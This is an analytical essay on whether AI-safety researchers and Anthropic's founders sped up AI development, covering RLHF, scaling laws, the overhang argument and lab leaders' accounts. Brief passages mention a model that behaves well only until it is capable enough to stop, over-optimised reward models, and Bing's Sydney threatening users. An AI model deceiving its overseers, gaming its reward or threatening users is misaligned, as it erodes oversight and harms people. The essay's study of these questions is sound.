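The larger change took effect on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

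Under the old rule, Anthropic had to consider only its own model and safeguards. It now also has to consider its rivals, and in a close race it may never have the lead that would permit a pause. The reasoning is coherent, because a careful lab that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But every lab can reason this way, and Altman already had in 2015, when he proposed a rival to Google. The change removed one of the strongest reasons to think that a lab founded by people worried about AI would slow down when others would not, although Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to pace itself.

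### Ellen's case against the founders

Ellen, who has helped run AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, argued in 2025 that Anthropic's founders had been "moderate accelerationists" all along. He meant that they repeatedly chose actions that sped up AI and justified them as safety measures, not that they wanted speed for its own sake.

He relies heavily on Hao's reporting about OpenAI. Amodei had wanted to apply human feedback to language models, which required a model good enough to discuss human values. He came to think that making the models larger was perhaps the fastest path to AGI. In April 2019 a small group of researchers showed an enlarged version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to Bill Gates, the last holdout against Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. The demonstration won him over just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft was about to supply a computer with 10,000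 advanced chips, and Amodei insisted on using all of them for a single model. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some wanted to proceed in smaller steps.

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Amodei and others published a paper showing that a language model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and computing power. Ellen complains that competitors learned from it where to put their money. In three years, he says, the team had increased data a hundredfold, model parameters a thousandfold and computing power ten-thousandfold. He guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

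Ellen then takes on three justifications that he attributes to the group.

- *Someone else would have done it.* He answers that Google invented the transformer, the network design that GPT uses, but its leaders would not pour resources into language models until ChatGPT frightened them.
- *Scaling first would leave time for safety.* The plan was to get ahead, keep the models private and make them safe. But OpenAI published its methods and sold access to GPT-3 within months.
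- *Scaling early would prevent a more dangerous jump later.* On this view, if AI developers wait, cheap computing power piles up unused, and AI may then improve too suddenly for anyone to adapt. Ellen replies that buying chips makes manufacturers produce more of them, so racing enlarges the supply that it was supposed to use up.

He called his own essay one-sided, and conceded that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work and that Alec Radford led it alongside Amodei. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong, without listing them, and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee had written down in advance the events that would make them resign, and said none had happened.

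Another reader objected to Ellen's reasoning rather than his facts, arguing that if people who worry about AI refuse to work at the frontier, only researchers who don't worry will be left there, and the delay may be short. This reader preferred language models to arrive early, while computing power was scarcer, because people would then have more time to study them before they became very capable. Ellen's point about chips applies here too, and he admitted he did not know how to model the overall effect.

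Most of his strongest evidence concerns OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, before Anthropic existed, and supports the claim that people with ties to effective altruism helped speed up language models. But by Hao's account Sutskever wanted to test his own belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted publicity and Altman wanted the biggest possible attempt, so OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, perhaps a year or two later. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj draws a similar lesson from the same reporting and admits that no one knows what would have happened otherwise. He compares the founders unfavourably with Leo Szilard, the physicist who at first kept his work on nuclear chain reactions secret and pushed for a bomb only when he feared that Germany was building one. By 2021 Anthropic's founders could no longer keep their main result secret,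 because they had already published it.

### Did a second lab speed up the first?

Without Anthropic, its founders would very likely have kept building large models. Amodei and Olah had worked at Google before OpenAI, and the team could have raised ordinary venture capital, as Tallinn says. Some might have stayed with Altman despite the quarrel. Kaplan, a professor at Johns Hopkins, could have gone back to physics, but that was unlikely because he had just found how to make AI improve predictably.

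Their departure may even have slowed OpenAI at first, since it lost much of the team behind GPT-3 and released GPT-4 almost three years after GPT-3. Other things could explain the gap, including the time needed to build larger computers and test the model.

The clearest sign that Anthropic sped up a rival is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 when its leaders heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and decided to release their own quickly using an older model. Anthropic did have a working Claude by then. ChatGPT alarmed Google, which merged its two AI laboratories in response, and led Meta and several Chinese companies to spend heavily on language models.

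If fear of Anthropic caused that launch, it set off the boom, but probably only months earlier than it would have started anyway. OpenAI had nearly finished GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, and a chatbot based on it would have alarmed Google just as much.

Its later effect on competitors is harder to measure. In 2023 Anthropic offered a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, far more than ChatGPT then allowed. Its 2024 models became favourites among programmers, and that October it was the first big lab to release a system that operates a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. OpenAI released a similar product three months later, too soon to have built it from scratch in response. By then OpenAI and Google were already racing each other, with Meta and Musk's xAI close behind, so one more competitor probably added less pressure than it would have in 2021. Programming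 is the most likely exception, because Anthropic led there long enough that its rivals had to catch up.

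## Safety research that made AI models more capable

Researchers who worried about advanced AI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make AI do what people want. The method, which trains a model on people's ratings, also helped turn a program that predicts text into a chatbot that millions of people used. Anthropic's founders had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and both companies kept using it after the founders left.

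Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021, gives the fullest account of how safety research fed into products. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. He saw some of this himself and relies on former colleagues and on books by Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby for the rest. He is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. His broader criticism is that the community's results contradicted its stated aims.

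### How people's ratings train a model

A language model such as GPT-3 learns by predicting the next word in text from the internet, which does not teach it to follow instructions. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls this training objective "misaligned" with what users want. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3 into a new model, InstructGPT.

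1. *Demonstrations.* Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. *Ratings.* The model gave several answers to the same prompt, and contractors ranked them. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
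3. *Reinforcement learning.* The model answered about 31,000 more prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher.

The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. In the usual version of the method, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

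Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

This saves a lot of labour, because people usually find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and the trained reward model can score any number of new answers without them. But the reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly, and training the language model too hard to raise its score produces answers that score well but that people dislike. The third step therefore includes a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model.

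The people who invented RLHF wanted a machine that does what people intend, and customers want much the same from software. In the OpenAI team's tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The training also made the model somewhat worse at some standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this an "alignment tax" and found a way to recover most of the lost performance. RLHF therefore seems to have added little to what GPT-3 knew, but it made that knowledge much easier to use, which a company needed in order to sell it.

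### From Christiano's proposal to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, the researcher most responsible for RLHF at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they judged best. He expected simple versions to have problems with very capable systems, because people might misjudge the consequences or a model might behave well only until it was capable enough to stop doing so.

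Paul Christiano wanted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to work so that researchers could move on to methods that addressed its problems. His proposal, iterated amplification, gives the human judge AI assistants. In debate, proposed by his colleague Geoffrey Irving, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. But until 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive to use for training AI, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong afterwards.

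Christiano joined OpenAI full-time that year. He considered testing the idea with simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The method worked on simulated robots and Atari games. He also tried it on a language model in 2017, with help from Alec Radford, who later built the first GPT model, but the results were too poor to pursue. Irving then led a larger team that got RLHF working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and the team trained a model to write summaries well enough that the method looked ready for products. Some team members began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, and their work became InstructGPT.

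Safety researchers wanted bigger language models because the early ones were too weak for their work. Irving told Mallaby that after struggling to get models to follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Amodei also favored stronger models because he wanted one good enough to discuss human values. According to Ngo, Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on GPT-1, and Amodei then pushed to scale it up to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly to help alignment research and partly, Ngo understands, to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

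Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favoured this aggressive scaling, but Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. Safety researchers therefore disagreed about whether bigger models were good for safety, and those who wanted them prevailed. The main ingredients of the GPT models also came from outside the community. Christiano points out that the transformer came from Google, and that Radford's decision to train one on large amounts of text had nothing to do with alignment.

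The scaling-laws paper of January 2020, by Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others, made the case for size in numbers. It measured a model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next word. With enough data and training, the loss fell with the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable values in the network) roughly as

loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" showed that doubling the size of a model cut its loss by about 5 per cent across a huge range of sizes. A company could therefore train small models and extrapolate the trend to estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying for it. Ngo thinks the paper did a lot to persuade academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

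Ngo originally cited the paper as proof that Amodei would not hold back even research that obviously sped up AI. Readers replied that OpenAI had withheld it for about six months, and one had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo had inferred Amodei's attitude from the fact that he was the paper's senior author. He withdrew the claim, though he remained puzzled that a paper could come out against its team leader's wishes.

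OpenAI's next step was WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet. John Schulman, who led that work, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but he specialised in reinforcement learning and had invented PPO. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2021 that models would be more honest if they could look things up. This argument persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join the project. A colleague from OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team says he told everyone involved at the time that it was a poor reason.

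Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code along with techniques from InstructGPT, and a researcher from the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the browsing because it was unreliable. If that is right, some people who joined a project to make AI more honest helped build the product that set off the AI boom. Christiano agrees that Schulman's team probably built ChatGPT but concludes that RLHF mattered less. He thinks Schulman would have made something equally good without the earlier work, since Schulman wanted to make useful things and GPT-3 had already led him to language models.

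### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind was slower to take language models seriously. Shane Legg had founded a safety team there and an "AGI team", which some staff nicknamed the "danger team". The AGI team trained characters in simulated worlds, on the theory that an agent needs something like a body to become intelligent. For a while it was building Gaia, a huge game world where agents would hunt and eat one another like animals. Ngo thinks nothing came of it. Demis Hassabis and his senior scientists had firm views about which algorithms would matter and paid relatively little attention to GPT-2, which they saw mainly as an engineering project.

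Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival at DeepMind from OpenAI "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not say so, but he could tell his new colleagues that they were falling behind. Hassabis doubted that a system could learn much from words without experience of the world they describe. Irving argued that people have that experience and put it into what they write. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis has said he expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy, but later accepted that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

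Ngo sees Irving's move as a clear case of a safety researcher spreading the race from one lab to another. The move probably led DeepMind to develop its language models sooner, but perhaps not by much, because OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020 and DeepMind's leaders would have seen what it could do even if Irving hadn't worked for them.

In its first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Anthropic set out to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper argued that researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because they had no general and capable AI to study, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Ngo objects that Anthropic had to create the assistant first, so it was not making an existing one safer. In 2022 Anthropic trained a successor with RLHF, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT,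 and later replaced some of the human ratings with ratings by an AI that followed written principles.

By late 2022 three labs had used RLHF to build an assistant. Two of them, DeepMind and Anthropic, are poor evidence of what the industry would have done without the community, because Irving and Anthropic's founders had learned the method at OpenAI. The InstructGPT paper provides better evidence, since it cites other groups that had already used human feedback as a reward for dialogue and translation systems, some of them before 2019. Someone would very likely have applied the method to large language models eventually, but these papers don't show whether that would have happened by November 2022.

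### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies could fix the obvious problems in cruder ways. In the discussion that followed, he gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had designed it to talk to ordinary users, while earlier models were tools for programmers, and had made it very easy to try. He also argued that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and that the release of GPT-4 would have shown them a few months later anyway.

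Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had set up RLHF between the two releases except Anthropic, which he discounted because it employed many of the same people. The gap was closer to two and a half years than the year and a half he gave, which helps his case. But he was wrong that RLHF was nearly the only difference. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, which Christiano named as a reason earlier chatbots had been so much worse.

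In 2026 Ngo sided with Habryka and cited the InstructGPT paper's most famous result, that contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo added that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would be strong evidence against Christiano's position, because RLHF would have beaten supervised fine-tuning, his preferred substitute, even though the supervised model had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

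The paper does not support the bracketed claim. The larger model in this comparison is plain GPT-3, which had no training on human data. The result held when the team prompted GPT-3 with examples of instructions being followed, but that is not fine-tuning. The mistake is easy to make because the chart that Ngo refers to scores every model by how often it beats a 175-billion-parameter supervised model. InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the comparison with plain GPT-3 shows that human data can matter more than size, but not which kind of human data made the difference.

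In a less famous but more relevant result from the same paper, InstructGPT beat the supervised baseline in 73.4 per cent of comparisons. This supports Ngo's conclusion better than the figure he chose. Users would notice a model that gave the better answer nearly three times out of four, so "nearly as well" seems to overstate how well imitation works. But a company without RLHF would have put more effort into collecting good demonstrations, and the paper does not test how far that would have closed the gap.

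Beth Barnes, a researcher whom Ngo consulted, raised another doubt. She thought the small model probably did so well because it was trained to please the same contractors who then judged it. The OpenAI team had checked for this in an experiment it called preliminary, and found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

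Two models that OpenAI sold in 2022 also come close to a direct test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated most highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, using a reward model and PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the newer model was only modestly better. One commenter had run small Turing tests on the older model and found it unimpressive, then found ChatGPT much better on the day of its release. Another thought ChatGPT was about equal to text-davinci-003. Together, those two impressions are consistent with RLHF having made a real difference. But OpenAI may have trained the two davinci models on different data, so nobody outside the company can be sure what caused any difference between them.

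In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it with supervised methods and no RLHF. On that assumption, Habryka treated Sydney as a test of a chatbot without RLHF and judged the result commercially unviable. Ngo repeated this argument in 2026. But Microsoft seems to have trained Sydney badly by any standard, which weakens the argument. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself constantly, which even text-davinci-002 did not do. Habryka conceded that poor data might explain Sydney's behaviour, but doubted it enough to suggest a bet.

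Another commenter suggested that RLHF may improve a model's typical answer only modestly but do much more to prevent its worst ones. A student looking for help with an essay cares about the typical answer, while a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot under its own name worries that users will share screenshots of the worst ones. This would explain much of the disagreement, since Christiano could be right about the quality of ChatGPT's answers while Habryka was right that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling it.

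Habryka and Christiano also estimated the size of the effect. Habryka thought ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was counting all AI spending, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so that $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. He then guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly to building AGI and would start a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano estimated that his own work from 2017 to 2020, including his early work on language models, had brought AGI forward by "a few days". Both were writing in early 2023, before most of the AI spending since ChatGPT's release, and both said their figures were rough.

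### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that even if RLHF did speed up AI, it made later progress slower and less abrupt. Anthropic's founders and Sam Altman made the same argument about piled-up computing power, and Remmelt Ellen criticised the founders for it. Advocates of this argument call the unused room for fast progress an overhang.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that AI becomes useful for studying dangerous behaviour when the largest training run uses 1,000 units of computing power, and dangerous at 4,000. In year 0 anyone can afford at most 100 units, and this limit doubles every year as chips get cheaper. In one scenario, labs always spend up to the limit. In the other, nobody takes AI seriously until year 6, when the largest run is still only 10 units. Labs can afford 6,400 by then, so they increase the size of their runs tenfold every six months.

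| | Labs spend to the limit | Labs wait until year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 1,000 units | Year 3.3 | Year 7.0 |
| Reach 4,000 units | Year 5.3 | Year 7.3 |
| Time to study nearly dangerous AI | 24 months | Under 4 months |

Waiting delays dangerous AI by two years but removes 20 months of the most useful time to prepare. Christiano thinks those 20 months are worth more than the delay, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to posing a risk. Someone who expects progress from theory, which does not need powerful models, would prefer the delay.

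Ngo answers, as Ellen did, that early spending increases the supply of chips. If the early boom in the example makes the limit quadruple every year instead of doubling, AI becomes dangerous in year 2.7, and the time to study it falls from 24 months to 12. Twelve months is still more than 4, but getting it now means giving up more than four and a half years of delay. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, so it is hard to argue that the supply of chips does not respond to demand.

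Ngo also thinks the argument excuses too much. Each person defends speeding up one input, such as investment, algorithms or public understanding, by assuming that some other input will limit progress. If people who worry about AI find reasons to speed up every input, no input is left to limit progress, a problem Ngo calls a "bottleneck of the gaps". In 2022 or 2023 he heard Altman argue in person that faster progress in algorithms would reduce a hardware overhang. Altman's later plan to raise enormous sums for new chip factories would have increased the supply of hardware, and Ngo concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives.

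Ngo's last objection is that several people who once relied on the overhang argument, including Christiano, now take seriously a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If they are right, he says, work they justified as a way of using up spare hardware has brought that moment closer. One reader reasonably replied that the overhang argument was always about how long the dangerous period lasts, not when it starts. A software-only singularity would still go more slowly with fewer chips, so reaching it early could help. Another reader accepted the principle but thought the timing had been about as bad as possible, because AI may start improving itself just as spending on hardware rises most steeply.

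Opinion among the people who do this work has moved towards Ngo. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, defended much of the RLHF work in his reply but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Neither side can settle the overhang dispute by logic alone, because it depends on how strongly early demand increases the supply of chips, and nobody had measured that when researchers began using the argument.

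### What the early start was for

Christiano defended RLHF mainly as a way to finish the simple method early so that researchers could start on the harder ones, rather than with the overhang argument. He admits he made a large mistake in expecting debate and similar methods to work on fairly small models, when they needed models about a hundred times larger. He therefore finds one criticism more compelling than the others, that he could have left RLHF to people who would have done it anyway and worked on something else in the meantime. Ngo is harsher, saying that, to a first approximation, the harder methods never came. He knows of only two serious attempts at them inside OpenAI, and neither got far.

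Marks thinks Ngo misunderstands how research works. He argues that if debate had seemed to succeed before anyone had tried RLHF, researchers could not have told whether the debate itself was helping or only the human ratings it included. He also thinks good alignment research will nearly always make AI easier to sell, because many of the faults customers complain about are alignment faults, so this side effect is not enough to condemn a project. He asked Ngo to weigh the benefits as carefully as the harms, and Ngo answered that nobody could estimate them reliably.

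A reader told Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the labs' methods, had praised the summarisation paper by Christiano's team. The team had realised that its method would break down if the model was optimised too hard for the reward, and had measured how much. Ngo said this moved him slightly, from thinking the work had gone wrong in a predictable way towards thinking it might have been a reasonable bet.

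When another commenter told Christiano that work has no effect if somebody else would have done it anyway, he replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main effect of most science. He is right, but the same point applies to products built with RLHF as well as to safety research. He answers that RLHF had little commercial value when he was developing it and that companies would have had it ready when they needed it. That is possible, but the version OpenAI had ready in 2022 came from his own team's work.

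Some people in the same circles chose not to publish. One commenter on Ngo's post described a small research group that discussed, at a meeting in early 2023, how much better language models would become if they had somewhere to write out their reasoning. The group kept the idea to itself and then struggled to find funding and keep its staff. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus had noticed a related technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, more than a year before it became widely known. She did not publicise it, and other people found it anyway. A commenter who had argued for the same silence at EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, is no longer sure that it achieved anything or that he would do it again.

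## What the heads of AI labs have said about the influence

Sam Altman made the strongest statement by any lab leader on 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." He said Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", "helped deepmind get funded" when AGI was far outside the "overton window" (the range of ideas people can voice without ridicule), and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), a newsletter article from later that month, reproduces the full text.

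Writers have since repeated Altman's compliment to Yudkowsky and tended to exaggerate it. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, calls Yudkowsky a guru who Altman "thinks deserves a Nobel Prize", omitting Altman's "might". Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025), a review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes Yudkowsky as "regarded as the founder of the field of artificial general intelligence", though Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg named the field and its roots are older. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits him with motivating the founders of effective altruism, though they had started with global poverty.

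### Checking Altman's claims

Altman's claim about interest in AGI holds for some founders and not others. Altman knew the AI-risk literature by 2015, but he has also described an interest that did not come from it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), he recalled a childhood of science, maths, computers and science fiction. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that the world had reached the singularity and that he had been waiting for it all his life, according to Lenta.ru's *Объявлено о приближении будущего из «Терминатора»* (2026). He was 15 when Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute. "All his life" may be an exaggeration, but a lifelong interest is hard to reconcile with his claim.

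Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding is the best documented. According to several accounts, Yudkowsky helped introduce the company's founders to Peter Thiel. Altman knew of this only secondhand, because he was running a start-up called Loopt in 2010. He also did not mention that Demis Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel anyway.

The claim about OpenAI is the hardest to assess. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote publicly to Altman, "So far as I can remember, we've never met." If he was critical to the decision to start OpenAI in 2015, it was through his writing or through people influenced by it, such as Bostrom. Altman's email proposing the project to Elon Musk that year is consistent with this, since it began with a question from the AI-risk literature. Much of the founders' belief in the danger came indirectly from Yudkowsky.

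None of this establishes Altman's claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" to speed up AGI. If Altman were right on every detail, Yudkowsky would have mattered a great deal to the founding of two companies, but that doesn't tell us how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result. On that question Altman offered only his opinion, which he marked with "IMO".

### Praise or provocation

Altman's post saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to bring AGI closer was an odd compliment, and probably a deeply wounding one. TIME (2023) reported that in April 2022 Yudkowsky had announced that his institute would pursue "Death With Dignity" and had put humanity's chance of survival at zero. Three weeks after praising Yudkowsky, Altman published a selfie with him and the musician Grimes. Smoking Robot interpreted the selfie as Altman hitting back at Yudkowsky, who had just told a podcast audience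 that AI was likely to kill everyone. That may be right about the selfie, but Altman's earlier post cannot have been a reply to the podcast, which came later.

Altman's remark about the Nobel Peace Prize can also be read as sincere. Later in February 2023 he published OpenAI's plans for AGI, which readers discussed on LessWrong under the title *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI arrives early and then improves gradually. He gave the overhang argument as one reason. Someone who believes this would think that a person who hastened AGI had done good, which makes the remark less sarcastic than it looks. Altman may well have meant the praise and also known how people would react to it.

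Either motive, teasing a critic or believing that speed is good, would lead Altman to overstate the influence. Some rationalists suspect that he courted people worried about AI while they could still have turned opinion against his company, then drifted away once ChatGPT had made it too big to need them. His praise came after ChatGPT, so it doesn't quite fit that theory.

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered the post point by point, but he had already given his view of OpenAI in 2021, when he wrote that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage the lab's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. He thought Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among people working on AI by turning the question into one of who should own the machine. So Yudkowsky does not deny that OpenAI's founders took the danger seriously, but he thinks starting a rival lab was an unreasonable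 response, which was also Scott Alexander's complaint in 2015.

Yudkowsky has an interest here too, since Musk had heard his arguments and blaming Musk makes Yudkowsky seem somewhat less responsible. He has at least consistently asked the labs to stop. In March 2023 he called for an international halt to the development of powerful AI, with governments prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement.

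### Legg on Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, credits Ray Kurzweil as the source of his ambition. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an October 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* around 2001 and came to believe its claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to use ever more of both would become ever more valuable, so someone would probably discover them. He expected that by the 2020s it would be possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

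From this he estimated an even chance of human-level AI by 2028. According to a 2023 TIME profile, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. He met Hassabis the year after finishing his thesis. These events form a fairly complete chain from a Singularity book to the founding of DeepMind, without Yudkowsky's involvement.

Legg's memory deserves some trust because he made the same forecast in 2011, in a blog post and in a LessWrong interview, long before events seemed to support it. He credited Kurzweil only later, when Kurzweil had worked for years at Google, DeepMind's owner. But it would not be surprising for a young engineer to read Kurzweil in 2001, and Legg gains little by naming him when he could have claimed the idea as his own.

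Legg was much less enthusiastic about the Singularity Institute. In a blog post written before he started DeepMind, he described its apparent view that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, working towards a provably correct design, could produce anything safe. He thought betting on "one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" meant almost certain failure. He wanted the institute to act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress, while general safety work continued in the background. Once a team began to make progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

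DeepMind was one such team, although the institute did not fund it. Legg had accepted the institute's worry about AGI but rejected its advice.

Patel also asked Legg about the charge that people who went into AI to make it safer had mostly made it more capable. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," Legg said. He added that DeepMind had not produced the 2012 image-recognition result that drew investors to the field, though AlphaGo had changed some minds. Good ideas are often "in the air", he said, and a researcher about to publish will find that somebody else has much the same result. He thought a lot of the progress would have happened "before too long anyway". In DeepMind's favor, he cited its safety group, which had made safety research more respectable. The group's first recruit, in about 2013, would work on safety only part-time because he feared harming his career.

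The admission is more credible than the qualification, because a man who has worried about AGI for twenty years has no obvious reason to say he hastened it unless he believes he did. Any founder in his position would like to believe the qualification, though it may still be correct.

### Hassabis

Hassabis credits nobody in the movement and traces his ambition to his teenage reading, but he now uses the movement's vocabulary. At an event in June 2026 he said that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He also warned there of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs. By 2026 "singularity" was an ordinary word for a chief executive to use, so his using it is weak evidence of where his ideas came from in 2010. He has always kept his distance from Yudkowsky's circle in public, and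 his account of his teenage reading would explain his ambition without that circle's influence, but not how he found an investor.

### Musk, before the trial and during it

Musk gave Bostrom credit by recommending *Superintelligence* in August 2014, more than a year before OpenAI opened. His later accounts are more about himself. *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT, saying he's a 'huge idiot'* (Berger, 2023) describes a May 2023 CNBC interview in which he regretted letting go of OpenAI.

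Musk's account under oath in 2026, which began with Larry Page's insult, suited his case. He was trying to return OpenAI to non-profit status, and a story in which the founders set out to build the opposite of Google helped to show that they had agreed on a charitable purpose. Crediting what he had read about AI would have helped him less. He did raise the extinction argument in court, by referring to *The Terminator*.

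Musk could be punished for lying under oath, but he could still choose which of several true causes to mention first. The jury never had to decide between his version and Altman's, so the 2015 emails remain the better evidence.

### The Amodeis and effective altruism

Dario and Daniela Amodei are the only founders with a reason to play down their connections, and both have done so. Both have declined the effective altruist label, and Daniela told an interviewer in 2025 that the term seemed a bit outdated to her. Their denials are consistent with the record of Dario's early pledge and the home he shared with Holden Karnofsky.

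By then, Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had made the "effective altruist" label damaging, and Donald Trump's allies have since used it against Anthropic. A denial is therefore very weak evidence of what influenced the Amodeis in 2016 or 2020, and an unprompted boast about the connection would have been stronger evidence.

Legg told Patel in an interview that he had known Dario since about 2005 and had talked with him on and off about the safety of AGI. If his rough date is right, the two met before GiveWell or LessWrong existed. Legg didn't say when those talks began, but Dario may have become interested in the subject partly through Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Effective altruism may then have given Dario money, colleagues and a way of justifying the work more than his original interest in it.

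### What a founder's word is worth

Sam Altman's account of why he helped start OpenAI has changed. In early 2025 he wrote on his blog that he and his colleagues had started the company "because we believed that AGI was possible", and that they were "excited to try to make our mark on history". He didn't mention extinction or the fear that Google would get there first, though his emails and blog posts from 2015 bring up both repeatedly. A contributor to *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, guesses that Altman believed in the danger in 2015, since Bostrom's book had come out the year before, and has let the fear go now that it is inconvenient. That seems likely, at least about 2015. OpenAI now sells to hundreds of millions of people, which gives Altman a commercial reason to say that excitement led to its founding.

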